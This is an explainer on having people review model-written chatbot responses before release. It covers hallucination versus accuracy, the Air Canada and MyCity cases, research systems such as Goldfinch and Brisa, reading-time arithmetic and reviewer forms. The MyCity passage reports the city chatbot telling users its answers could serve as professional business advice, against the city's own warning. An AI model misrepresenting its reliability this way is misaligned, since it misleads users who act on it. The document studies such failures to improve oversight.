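# Manual review of chatbot responses written by language models before release

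## Why chatbot responses are written by a model and checked before release

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Airlines and city governments use chatbots to answer questions from the public, and museums have built some that play dead artists. A chatbot's makers can get its replies in three ways.

People can write all of a chatbot's replies by hand, producing a scripted chatbot that matches whatever the user typed to a line in the script. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, can instead write each reply during the conversation. In this approach, called live generation, nobody reads a reply before the user does. A third approach falls between these two. A language model writes many replies in advance, people read them in a step called manual review before release, and the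 chatbot may use only the ones they approve.

A response is a piece of text that the chatbot can give a user in a given situation. A batch is a set of responses that the model generates together and that reviewers see before any user does. Responses that pass review go into the approved set. When no approved response fits the user's message, the chatbot needs a fallback, such as an apology or a transfer to a member of staff.

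### Coverage, fluency, delay and control

Scripts give the most control, since their writers know every line. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a report for the American research organisation MITRE, describe conventional chatbots as following structured paths through preapproved content. They add that earlier research had trouble showing that chatbots beat a plain page of frequently asked questions. But a script covers only the questions its writers prepared for, and a line that has to answer fifty wordings of the same question tends to sound generic.

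With live generation, the model can reply to nearly anything in fluent prose that picks up the user's own wording, but the organisations running these systems have less control over what it says. Stanley and Lettie note that these organisations find the output hard to predict, and that it can be inaccurate or dangerous. Live generation can also be slow. In the city's own tests, New York City's chatbot, MyCity, took more than 12 seconds to produce at least a tenth of its replies to one group of questions, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025). The auditors held it to a five-second standard, while the agency argued that a much looser one applied.

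Developers often try to regain control through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program searches a collection of documents and the model composes a reply from the results. The model may still misdescribe the documents or add claims that conflict with them. Tighter restrictions can also make a chatbot less useful, as Løvlie (2026) found in Danish museums in *If These Walls Could Talk*. The National Gallery of Denmark limited a chatbot playing the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen to a set of curated sources. The chatbot then couldn't answer most questions visitors might ask, so the museum printed cards with questions that would work. At the Workers Museum in Copenhagen, Løvlie and a student instead gave the model written instructions, a looser restriction. The chatbot frequently departed from them, yet visitors and staff liked it better when the instructions restricted it less.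 Løvlie gives no counts for any of these findings, so they are evidence that the trade-off exists but give little indication of its size.

The main advantage of writing responses in advance is that users get exactly the text that a reviewer approved. A model also drafts quickly, so the approved set can be much larger and more varied than a script that people write line by line, and the prose is as fluent as the model can make it. During the conversation, the program only has to find a response, which usually takes less time than writing one.

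An approved set of responses still has limited coverage. Google engineers who sampled 10 million short email replies found that more than 40% of them occurred only once, which suggests that conversation quickly goes beyond any list. An approved set therefore suits a chatbot whose makers can foresee most of the situations it will face. For other chatbots, Stanley and Lettie suggest using preapproved responses for specific high-stakes questions and live generation for other queries, though nobody reviews the live responses before users see them.

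### Two practices that resemble review before release

In some services, the model drafts each message during the conversation, and a member of staff edits or approves it before the user sees it. This person has an advantage over someone reviewing a batch, because they can check the draft against the user's actual message. But the user has to wait, and the work grows with every message, whereas reviewing 5,000 responses before release takes the same amount of work whether they go on to serve a hundred users or a million.

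Other organisations read transcripts after the chatbot has answered users. Staff at New York's technology agency went through reports of users' questions and the MyCity chatbot's answers. The reports for July and August 2025 listed several problems that needed fixing, including inaccurate responses that users had already received. Transcripts are still worth reading when there is an approved set of responses, because they record what people really ask, which the reviewers of a batch can only guess.

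### From hand-written dialogue to model-written batches

ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, formed replies by matching patterns in the user's sentence and substituting words. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, point out that this gave an illusion of understanding while often just parroting the user. Later designers either wrote more templates or had the program retrieve a reply from a large store of past conversations. Neither method scaled well to conversation about current topics. According to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), it is impractical for people to keep searching for current material by hand and adding it to scripts.

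Google's Smart Reply, which offers short ready-made answers to emails, is an early large-scale case of people vetting a fixed list. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network that could compose replies freely, but the engineers had it choose from a prepared set instead. The network had learned from real email, so its most likely reply might be ungrammatical ("your the best!"), too familiar ("thanks hon!") or rude ("Leave me alone"). Banning words would catch profanity and misspellings, but not the many ways of giving offence in clean language.

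They built that set from the few million most frequent sentences in users' email, stripped of identifying details. They started with about 100 hand-made groups, such as "thanks", each with three to five examples. An algorithm then spread the labels to similar sentences and discovered further groups. Human raters checked the top members of each group. A rater saw one response, the group's label and a few examples, and decided whether the response belonged there.

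The raters validated only what a response meant. Nobody asked them whether it was true or might offend. This omission was tolerable for Smart Reply because a response like "Sure, I'll be there" makes no claim that a rater could check, and the user still had to pick one of three suggestions before anything was sent. A separate model also withheld suggestions where a short reply would be inappropriate, such as on sensitive topics. The system produced about 12,900 different suggestions a day and assisted with 10% of replies from the mobile version of Google's Inbox. A follow-up, *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), kept the fixed set of responses and changed how the system searched it.

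Soon afterwards, conversational chatbots began using language models to write responses. Stanford's team entered its chatbot, Chirpy Cardinal, in the Alexa Prize in 2019, a contest for university teams building chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant. None of the previous round's top three had used neural text generation, but *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) reports that the Stanford team found the language model GPT-2 a key tool. A model that can write dialogue during a conversation can also write it in advance. Reviewing such text is a bigger job than the Smart Reply raters had, because the sentences are new and many make claims.

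### The three checks

Reviewers read a batch of responses for hallucination, factual accuracy and offensive content. The first two are easy to confuse. A hallucination is a statement that is contradicted or not supported by the source text, which is the document or data the response is supposed to rest on. Invented claims about the chatbot itself, such as a line about its childhood, also count. Factual accuracy means that a statement is true of the world when the user receives it, whatever the source text says.

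Suppose a swimming pool's chatbot uses a leaflet from January as its source text. The leaflet gives the weekday opening time as 7 a.m. and the price of an adult swim as £5, but the pool raised the price to £6 in June.

| | True when the user receives it | False when the user receives it |
|---|---|---|
| **Source text supports it** | "We open at 7 a.m. on weekdays." | "An adult swim costs £5." (The leaflet is out of date.) |
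| **Source text does not support it** | "An adult swim costs £6." (Correct, but the leaflet gives £5.) | "Children under ten swim free." (The leaflet is silent, and the pool charges them.) |

The bottom row holds the hallucinations, and the right-hand column holds the inaccuracies. A reviewer who only compares responses with the leaflet will approve the £5 line and reject the £6 one, even though £6 is the correct price. Fixing the £5 line requires a new leaflet, from which the model can then write a correct response. The line about children needs to be deleted, and the model may need different instructions.

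Published definitions of "hallucination" often merge two ideas, output that is false and output that departs from the approved sources. Stanley and Lettie use one category, false information, for output that contradicts either known facts or the documents supplied, and they also call it "hallucination". New York's technology agency counted both false answers and answers from outside its approved websites as hallucinations. Løvlie uses the word for anything untruthful. The agency's claim of "nearly zero hallucinations" for MyCity means little unless readers know which of these its staff were counting.

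Offensive content is wording that insults, demeans, sexualises or threatens, or that endorses such wording from the user. Endorsement is included because a harmless sentence can become offensive depending on what it replies to. Dinan and colleagues give the example of "I agree with you!" as a reply to a hateful remark. A reviewer who sees only the response cannot catch this. The audience also matters. Dinan and colleagues describe a chatbot that read out a news story declaring Santa Claus dead, which is a problem only if children are listening.

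A fault is any defect that should lead a reviewer to reject or edit a response. Three measures describe how well a review deals with faults. Suppose that 50 responses in a batch of 1,000 are faulty. The prevalence, or share of responses with a fault, is 5%. A reviewer who marks 40 of those 50 has a catch rate of 80%. If the same reviewer also marks 19 of the 950 sound responses, the false alarm rate is 2%. Rejecting every marked response leaves 941, of which 10, or about 1.1%, are faulty. Nearly a third of the rejected responses were sound, despite the low false alarm rate, because the batch contained far more sound responses than faulty ones. The same measures apply to an automated filter, which is software that accepts or flags a response without a person reading it.

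### Air Canada and MyCity

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight to Toronto. According to its response, someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same response linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction within a week of booking the first. The airline later admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but the two sides could not settle.

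British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled on the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

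Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the false response could have come from a script, although many accounts treat the case as one about language models. The decision establishes that a company can owe money for a false response, and nothing in its reasoning would exempt a company whose reviewer had approved the response. The error was also easy to find, since anyone reading the response with the linked page open would have seen the contradiction.

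New York City's MyCity chatbot certainly generated its answers live. The Mayor's Office promised business owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). At a panel in March 2024, the city's small business commissioner brought up the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." That same month, reporters asked the chatbot basic legal questions and got answers that would have led businesses to break the law: that employers could take workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The city then warned users not to treat the answers as professional advice. But when the reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's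 *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024).

The Comptroller's auditors tested the MyCity chatbot again in 2025. It refused to answer when they asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question word for word. Changing "NYC" to "nyc" could also alter the outcome. The agency reported accuracy above 95%, but it calculated this as a share of the prompts its system recorded. As a share of the questions users asked, the auditors found accuracy of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. They also reported that 50 of 70 user ratings were negative. This is weaker evidence because users asked more than 2,200 questions over the two months, and annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating.

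The repeated trash question is the most informative of these results for anyone choosing between live generation and an approved set of responses. The agency said in its defence that generative AI does not always give consistent answers. If so, a tester who checks an answer one day learns only a little about what a user will get the next, and no amount of testing can provide the same assurance as reading the exact text users will receive.

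Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who inherited the chatbot, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that the "beta test has ended", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In October the same administration proposed a rule that would make private companies disclose automated customer service, offer customers a person instead, and avoid irrelevant or incorrect answers, according to Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026).

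## Generating the batch and working out how much there is to read

An approved set begins with a list of situations, because a model can write a response in advance only if somebody has anticipated what the user might say. Developers have made these lists by simulating users and by collecting real questions. The method largely determines how much text people will have to read.

### Chirpy Cardinal: responses to simulated users

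Chirpy Cardinal, the Stanford chatbot that used GPT-2 in 2019, returned to the Alexa Prize in 2023 with a new design. Its developers wanted the fluency of a language model without the delay, and text they could edit. *Dialogue Distillery* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes Goldfinch, a program that had models write much of the chatbot's conversation beforehand.

The conversation consists of units called supernodes. A supernode holds a line for the chatbot to open with, such as a question about the user's favourite food, and a set of responses to what the user may say next. Goldfinch produced the responses in four steps:

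1. A language model played the user. The prompt gave it a persona, such as a lonely 70-year-old with stories to share or a 10-year-old who likes television, and asked for ten plausible replies to the chatbot's line. Across many personas this gave about 200 replies.
2. Software grouped the replies, so that similar ones would get the same response. Replies that named the same thing, such as Paris, went together, and an algorithm sorted the rest by similarity of meaning.
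3. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, wrote candidate responses for each group. Goldfinch kept the one that GPT-3 produced most often.
4. Goldfinch wrote a rule for matching a real user's words to a group, then added the rule and the response to the chatbot's code. A round typically added about 50 responses.

A newer model, ChatGPT-3.5, then wrote a follow-up question for each response. Each question could become its own supernode, with about 50 more responses. By default, the chatbot asked two prepared questions in a row before a live model took over.

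The third step only finds the response that the model gives most consistently, so it can't be relied on as a quality check. If GPT-3 usually got a fact wrong, Goldfinch would keep the wrong version. The prompt also asked for "dramatic flair" and for a chatbot that seems worldly, which encourages the model to invent claims about the chatbot itself. In one published example, the chatbot replies "That's actually my favorite as well!" whichever Harry Potter book the user names as a favourite.

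The finished system had 2,859 supernodes, and 2,757 of them dealt with one specific thing, such as Taylor Swift or broccoli. The team chose these things from real conversations, taking the 500 to 1,000 that users mentioned most in each category. In rated conversations from July and August 2023, the specific supernodes could respond to 78% of the replies that named something after the question about favourite foods, compared with 17% across all supernodes. A question about food has a narrower range of likely answers than open conversation, so a team can write out most of them. Developers can therefore make an approved set cover more replies by choosing the chatbot's questions carefully.

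Guessing a user's exact words works much less well. Another part of Chirpy Cardinal predicted a few likely replies while the user was still thinking. On a test set of short replies, its best version was right 25% of the time, while guessing "yes" and "yeah" was right 15% of the time. This is why the grouping in the second step matters so much.

Users gave an average rating of 3.59 out of 5 to conversations that reached the generated supernodes about places and relaxation, compared with 3.24 for conversations that didn't. The team did not assign users to the two groups at random, and people who stay long enough to reach a follow-up question may already be enjoying themselves. The team also asked GPT-3.5 to compare conversations from the generated supernode about places with conversations from its handwritten predecessor. GPT-3.5 clearly preferred the generated ones overall, but gave the same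 answer in all three repeats for only about half of the conversations. GPT-3.5 also wrote the user replies in that test, so no real users took part.

Chi and colleagues report that paid online crowd workers verified the chatbot's generated factoids, such as one about the world's largest pizza. They don't say how many factoids the workers read or what share were wrong. They describe no such check for the other generated lines. Goldfinch added those lines to the code automatically, though developers could edit or remove them.

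*Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023), Amazon's overview of the contest, calls the result "a human inspectable resource" but does not say that anyone inspected all of it. The ratings are therefore evidence about prepared responses in general, but only weak evidence about responses that people have reviewed. The overview also notes that 2023 was the first year in which chatbots with little or no hand-curated dialogue performed very well. By then, a team needed a reason beyond ratings to write responses in advance, such as speed or control over the text.

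### Brisa: drafts for questions that users have asked

Brisa is an asthma chatbot that researchers at Imperial College London tested on 150 adults in 2023, through WhatsApp and a website. Cook, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *A text-based conversational agent for asthma support*, explain that most of it follows a script, which takes users through a risk assessment, weekly symptom tracking and advice on triggers such as pets and cold weather. From the second of the trial's three waves, users could also type their own questions, which the chatbot handled as follows:

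1. Software compared the question with a database of questions and answers that medical professionals had verified. If it found a match, the user received the approved answer.
2. If it found none, the chatbot directed the user to a reputable website and an asthma helpline. Meanwhile GPT-3.5 drafted an answer, which the system stored without showing it to the user.
3. An asthma specialist could later review and edit the draft. Once approved, it went into the database for the next person who asked.

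This method produces far fewer responses than Goldfinch because the model writes only when someone asks something new, but the first person to ask never gets the answer. The trial hardly tested the method, since only 12 users opened the feature and they asked 24 questions.

The researchers had told the model to draw on the websites of the National Health Service and a lung charity, but they could not rule out hallucination, so they refused to send drafts directly to users. In their experiments, answers were also sometimes incomplete. An answer about what to do in an asthma attack might paraphrase the main steps correctly but leave out a caveat about certain medicines. Every sentence in such an answer can be true and agree with the source text, so a reviewer who looks only for false or unsupported statements will approve it. Cook and colleagues add that experts have refined the standard wording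 of this advice over many years. For such advice, copying the official text is safer than asking a model to rephrase it.

Before the launch, two respiratory physicians read every path through the scripted dialogue. Three asthma nurses and a general practitioner tried out successive prototypes. The team analysed 54 items of feedback from this stage. The counts below were calculated from the percentages the team published.

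| Type of feedback | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dead ends, where the conversation could not continue | 20 | 37% |
| Ideas for improvement | 12 | 22.2% |
| Other, mainly small software bugs | 9 | 17% |
| Problems with the dialogue, such as awkward phrasing | 7 | 13% |
| Failure to understand the user | 3 | 5.6% |
| Typing and grammar mistakes | 3 | 5.6% |

Dead ends made up the largest group. A reviewer reading responses one by one from a spreadsheet would probably miss them, because each response may be good on its own and the fault lies in what follows it. Reviewers therefore need a way to try the conversation as well as read it.

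The table has no row for medical errors. The physicians confirmed that the script was accurate, but Cook and colleagues don't say how many corrections it needed first, or how many of GPT-3.5's drafts the specialists approved, edited or rejected. The physicians also read transcripts of patients' conversations after the launch and identified no problems. Brisa shows that a small medical team can run this kind of review, but it gives no estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch.

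Of the 69 people who completed the exit survey in the second and third waves, 80% said they could trust the responses to be accurate. Only 49% felt the interaction went both ways, and 46% felt the chatbot responded to them personally. The Net Promoter Score, which subtracts the share of people unlikely to recommend a product from the share very likely to, was -7 on a scale from -100 to 100.

The researchers suspect that ChatGPT, which spread rapidly during the trial, had raised people's expectations. This is plausible, but nobody in the trial used a live model for comparison. The survey also covered the whole chatbot, most of which was scripted, so its results reflect the fixed dialogue more than the reviewed drafts. The 80% figure measures patients' trust, which is weak evidence that the medical advice was correct because patients have few ways to check it.

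### Ghostwriter: writers choosing among generated lines

Several people who tried Brisa complained of repetition. Video game studios have the same problem with barks, the short lines that background characters say when something happens, because a player may hear a guard react to the same event hundreds of times. Ubisoft's *The Convergence of AI and Creativity* (2023) introduced Ghostwriter, a tool that drafts barks for the company's scriptwriters. The writer describes a character and the kind of line needed, then picks one of two versions and edits it freely. The tool's suggestions improve after thousands of such choices.

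Ben Swanson presented Ghostwriter, which he created, at a developers' conference that March. Francis (2023) reports in *Here are more details on Ubisoft's Ghostwriter AI tool from GDC 2023* that writers could also discard a line entirely. They mostly used the tool to paraphrase, for example when they needed ten versions of "I'm reloading!" and had run out of ideas after the first few. Ubisoft did not use it for cinematic scenes or for the history of its fictional worlds. In Axios' *Ubisoft's new AI writing tool still requires human writers* (2023), Swanson describes it as a way to help writers, not put them out of work.

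Swanson also showed rough data on which lines the writers kept. The writers often accepted paraphrases in a "confident" or "excited" tone, rejected "irritated" ones more often, and rejected "curious" ones almost every time. These rejections do not measure how common problems are, since a writer may reject a line because it is dull. But a team that logs its reviewers' verdicts by type of request can stop generating the types that reviewers nearly always reject.

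The better of two lines may still be unfit to use, so a writer choosing between them has to remember to discard both if both are faulty. People may also prefer the less truthful line. *TWIZ* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2023) compared fun facts that GPT-4 wrote for a cooking chatbot with facts that people had collected by hand. Annotators chose the generated fact in two-thirds of the comparisons and found it much more relevant to the recipe, but they rated the generated facts less truthful on average (1.50 against 1.78 on a scale from 0 to 2).

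This matters little for a guard who shouts that he is reloading, because the line contains hardly anything to check. A chatbot's developers could still use Ghostwriter's method to get livelier wording, as long as someone then reviews each chosen line by itself. They would also have more to read, because a writer who keeps one line from every pair has to read at least 6,000 lines to get 3,000.

### How the reading grows

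Branching conversations grow quickly with each round of replies. *LLMberjack* (2026), a tool for making conversations with several speakers, used GPT-4.1 to write trees of replies among four simulated people. One person opened the discussion and all four replied. All four then replied to each of those replies, and did so once more. Each tree had 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 messages, from which annotators selected and edited a single conversation.

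A chatbot like Chirpy Cardinal has many more branches. Suppose it has *n* responses to the user's first reply, and each ends with a follow-up question that has *n* responses of its own. The second turn then has *n* × *n* responses, and turn *k* has *n*ᵏ. The time needed to read them is:

**hours = responses × reviewers × minutes per response ÷ 60**

With 50 branches per turn, and two reviewers who each spend one minute on every response, the totals are:

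| Turn | Responses at that turn | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 83 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 4,167 |

Reading the third turn alone would take one person more than two years of full-time work. Chi and colleagues wrote that the number of nodes becomes "completely unmanageable" beyond a certain depth. They don't give the total number of responses in their 2,859 supernodes. If each supernode held three responses, two reviewers would need about 286 hours at the same pace, and if each held 50, they would need about 4,765.

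A more typical batch might contain 3,000 responses. Suppose 90 of them are faulty, a prevalence of 3%, though the company doesn't know this yet. Two reviewers who each read the whole batch at one minute per response need 3,000 × 2 × 1 ÷ 60 = 100 hours in total, or 50 hours each. They would need the same 100 hours if only nine responses were faulty. Even if they caught every fault, the reading time per fault would then rise from a little over one hour to about 11 hours. So as models improve and produce fewer faults, reviewers spend longer finding each one.

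The 3% is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, and actual batches can be far worse. Ferreira and colleagues had two models write short, appealing descriptions of 100 recipes. Annotators compared the descriptions with the recipes' ingredient lists and found invented ingredients in 29% of one model's descriptions and 57% of the other's. Both models were small even for 2023, and a current one would probably do better. A team can estimate its own rate by reading a small random sample before it generates the full batch.

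One minute per response is an assumption too. It may be more than enough for a remark about pizza, but it is much too short for medical advice that the reviewer has to compare with a guideline. At three minutes per response, the batch of 3,000 takes the two reviewers 300 hours between them. The formula also leaves out the time they spend settling disagreements and rereading edited responses. If they edit a tenth of the batch and both read the new versions, at one minute each, that adds 10 hours.

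The estimate also depends on what a team counts as one response. *GRILLBot-v2* (Fischer, Tecklenburg and colleagues, 2023) describes a University of Glasgow chatbot that guides people through recipes and household jobs. Its developers had ChatGPT write whole tasks in advance, and people reviewed every task and its images. A task could have up to ten steps, each with a text for the chatbot to speak and a longer one for the screen. A reviewer who spent one minute on a ten-step task would have three seconds for each of its 20 texts and no time for the images. Fischer and colleagues report that reviewing generated material was much faster than curating it by hand, but they give no timings that a team could use for the minutes in the formula.

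### Cutting the load

Leaving out branches that few users will reach reduces the reading most. Chirpy Cardinal's developers still did this by hand, looking at the traffic and switching off follow-up questions that users rarely triggered. If they followed up only 10 of the 50 branches at each turn, the third turn would have 10 × 10 × 50 = 5,000 responses instead of 125,000. Two reviewers could read those 5,000 in 167 hours.

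Traffic data exist only after launch, so a team preparing its first batch has to guess which branches matter. The sizes of the groups in the simulated replies give a rough idea. But rare situations can be the most serious. The few questions that Brisa's users typed included how to deal with an asthma attack and whether to use an inhaler during pregnancy. A team that pruned by frequency alone might drop both. It makes more sense to keep a branch if it is common or dangerous to get wrong.

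Developers can also let branches rejoin. Chirpy Cardinal's supernodes depend little on what came before, so a chat about pizza and a chat about Paris can both lead to the same question about hobbies. Reviewers then read that question and its responses only once, no matter how many paths lead there. But some users will see a response after lines that the reviewer never saw next to it. A cheerful change of subject that reads well after a chat about pizza may be hurtful after someone has mentioned a death in the family.

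Removing duplicates saves less time, but it is easy. If 600 of the 3,000 responses repeat others written for the same situation, deleting them saves 20 hours. Identical responses to two different situations still need two readings, because a response can suit one situation and not the other. Near-duplicates need more care. "The pool opens at 7 a.m. on weekdays" and "The pool opens at 7 a.m. on weekends" differ by one word, and software that compares meanings may well group them as duplicates. If the team then deletes one unread, the chatbot loses some coverage, and if the team approves both after reading only one, users may get a false opening time.

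Templates can cut the reading further. A template is a sentence with gaps that the program fills during the conversation. In one of Chirpy Cardinal's templates, the bot calls the food the user has named "one of my favorite things to eat up here in the cloud" and praises its use of a particular ingredient, which the program looks up in a database. A reviewer can approve the fixed words once instead of separately for each food in the database.

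However, the reviewer has not read what goes into the gaps. The program uses this template only if the database lists an ingredient for the food, but it cannot check whether the ingredient is right. The developers also wrote software to check their templates, and it once caught 240 errors. It looked for technical mistakes such as missing values, so a grammatical sentence saying that pancakes contain garlic would pass. Another response in the same file begins "I especially love how" and leaves a live model to finish the sentence, so the reviewer can approve only those four words in advance.

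Even correct entries can produce a bad sentence. Suppose a team has 20 templates and a list of 150 foods, which make 3,000 sentences. Two reviewers could read the templates and the list separately, 170 items in all, in under six hours, instead of the 100 hours it would take to read every sentence. They would find clumsy wording and wrong entries, but they might approve the template "You can eat {food} raw" while thinking of carrots, and approve "chicken" because it is a food. Reading a sample of completed sentences would expose some of these bad combinations. To rule them out, the team has to read all 3,000 sentences or give each template its own list of suitable foods.

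Templates also lose some of the variety that makes language models attractive. The TWIZ team wrote templates by hand for an earlier version of its recipe descriptions and found the results too alike, so it switched to generated descriptions, which introduced invented ingredients.

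## Choosing reviewers, written rules and verdicts

Two reviewers can each spend 50 hours on the same 3,000 responses and approve quite different sets. Their choices depend on what they can see, the questions on the form and how much they know about the subject.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer needs the response, the user message that triggers it, the turns before that message and the source text. Without the user's message and the earlier turns, a reviewer can't tell whether "I agree with you!" endorses something hateful, or whether a cheerful change of subject follows news of a death. The reviewer also needs the source text to tell an invented price from a real one.

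One response usually serves a group of similar messages, as in Goldfinch. The reviewer should see several messages from the group, including the least typical one, because a response that suits most of them may not suit that one. If several conversations lead to the same response, the reviewer should also see more than one of those conversations.

*First-AID* (Menini, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool for creating dialogues from documents, with a layout that suits reviewing responses. The screen shows the source text on the left, the dialogue in the middle and the passages that support each turn on the right. Clicking on a passage highlights it in the source text. A language model can suggest the supporting passages, which saves time, but a reviewer who reads only the highlighted passage may miss a caveat two paragraphs further down.

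### Three questions and four verdicts

The quickest review form has a single question, whether the response is acceptable. But the three checks involve different work: comparing the response with the source text, finding evidence outside it, and imagining how the user will take the words. A reviewer who gives only an overall verdict may do one of these carefully and skip the others, and the team can't tell from the verdict whether this happened.

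Separate answers also show the team whether to update the source text or change the model's instructions.

Here is a sample form, filled in for the swimming pool's chatbot. A "yes" to any question means a fault, so that a tired reviewer doesn't have to remember which answer is the good one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Earlier turns | None, apart from the chatbot's greeting |
| User's message | "When do you open on Monday? I'm bringing my son, who's nine." |
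| Response | "We open at 7 a.m., and children under ten swim free." |
| Source text | The pool's leaflet, January edition |
| Does the source text contradict or fail to support any statement? | Yes. The leaflet gives no price for children. |
| Is any statement false today? | Yes. Reception says that the pool charges children under ten. |
| Could the wording offend, given the user's message? | No |
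| Is there any other fault, such as missing advice or a dead end? | No |
| Verdict: accept, edit, reject or refer to an expert | Edit |
| Edited text | "We open at 7 a.m. Reception can tell you the price for children." |
| Reviewer and date | |

"Accept" adds the response to the approved set exactly as written. "Edit" is for a fault the reviewer can fix in a few words with the evidence at hand. Someone else should then read the new version, because people are bad at spotting their own mistakes. "Reject" is better when the response needs rewriting, since a model can produce a replacement in seconds.

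"Refer to an expert" is for a question that the reviewer can't settle. The form should allow "unsure" as an answer to each question, and the rules should forbid accepting a response with any "unsure" answer. Otherwise a reviewer with 2,000 responses left will be tempted to accept a plausible sentence without being sure it's correct.

### Who can judge what

| Reviewer | Hallucination | Factual accuracy | Offensive content |
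|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Short, plain source texts | Simple facts that anyone can look up | How ordinary readers react, if the workers resemble the users |
| Trained staff | Most source texts, and claims about the chatbot itself | The organisation's own prices, hours and policies | Wording that the organisation's rules forbid |
| Domain experts | Technical source texts | Specialist claims, and advice that leaves out something important | Wording that may hurt people they work with, such as patients |

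Crowd workers are usually the cheapest reviewers. In *Towards AI-Driven Healthcare*, Calle, Shao and colleagues (2024) report from earlier research that they tend to judge text more by its length and grammar than by its accuracy and consistency. This is a poor way to check a language model's responses, because its false sentences are usually as grammatical as its true ones.

Calle and colleagues recruited seven certified tobacco treatment specialists to review short messages that six language models had written to help people stop smoking. The models worked from four expert-written examples each time. Before the review, software removed repetitive and very short messages and some that were off topic. Each specialist rated 100 messages, including some by human experts, from 1 to 10 for quality, accuracy, credibility and persuasiveness. The specialists also decided whether each message met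 their profession's training standards and was ready to use.

| Who wrote the messages | Share ready to use |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71% |
| Human experts | 48% |
| OPT-30B | 40% |
| OPT-13B | 33% |
| OPT-6.7B | 25% |
| GPT-J-6B | 22% |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 19% |

The last three models did significantly worse than the human experts in the share of messages that passed and on all four ratings. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and the other models were much smaller, so a current model would probably do better than any of them.

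The 48% pass rate for human experts' messages is harder to explain, because those messages came from a library that researchers had validated in clinical trials. One reason may be that the specialists did not see the situations behind the messages, such as social pressure to smoke or stress eating during withdrawal, as Calle and colleagues acknowledge. Some specialists may also have been stricter than others. The 29% failure rate for ChatGPT's messages is a poor estimate of how many were faulty, because many of the rejected messages may have been sound in the right situation.

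The ratings are also a reason to distrust a single overall question about whether a message is ready to use. ChatGPT's messages passed far more often than the human experts'. They also scored significantly higher for how well they were written (7.46 against 6.47), but not for accuracy, credibility or persuasiveness. The specialists may have been rewarding good prose when they decided which messages passed.

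Experts can also accept a model's mistakes. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes a lawmaker's summary of a 2023 experiment in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a systematically biased model assisted them. Expert reviewers, like any others, should therefore check doubtful claims against a guideline instead of judging by whether they sound right.

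Since experts are expensive, trained staff can read the whole batch and refer doubtful responses to them. If staff refer 5% of 3,000 responses and an expert spends three minutes on each, the expert needs 7.5 hours. But staff can refer only what they recognise as doubtful, and asthma advice that omits a warning looks fine to most people. An expert should therefore read every response on a dangerous subject, as Brisa's physicians read every path through its script.

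People who have been in the user's position can spot some faults more easily than other reviewers. Suzy is a chatbot for people recovering from drug or alcohol problems, and its developers consulted five peer recovery coaches, who support patients and have been through recovery themselves. These sessions suggested that Suzy's structured format for setting goals might confuse patients used to a different approach. A clinician checking the facts would have had little reason to object to this format.

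### How long editing takes

Menini and colleagues timed 50 people as they edited generated dialogues. The participants came from four European countries and were professional fact-checkers and members of organisations that counter hate speech. They used First-AID to produce dialogues that answered false or hateful claims with material from fact-checking articles. They tried three methods, with a short tutorial and 20 minutes of practice for each. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

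| Method | Seconds per dialogue | Turns per dialogue | Seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing everything by hand | 1,006 | 4.74 | 212 |
| Editing a complete generated dialogue | 825 | 6.25 | 132 |
| Choosing among suggestions for each turn, then editing | 479 | 3.98 | 120 |

Choosing turn by turn saved only 12 seconds per turn compared with editing a complete dialogue. The saving per dialogue was far larger, mostly because participants produced shorter dialogues when choosing turn by turn. Both methods were much faster than writing by hand. Menini and colleagues did not measure how many errors remained, so the quickest method may not have left the fewest.

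At 132 seconds each, editing 300 of a batch's 3,000 responses would take 11 hours, plus the time others spend reading the new versions. Editing 1,000 would take about 37 hours, and at that point the team would do better to change the model's instructions and generate the batch again. The 132 seconds is an average that includes linking each turn to its source and counts turns that needed no changes, so a badly flawed response could take much longer.

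### Calibration rounds

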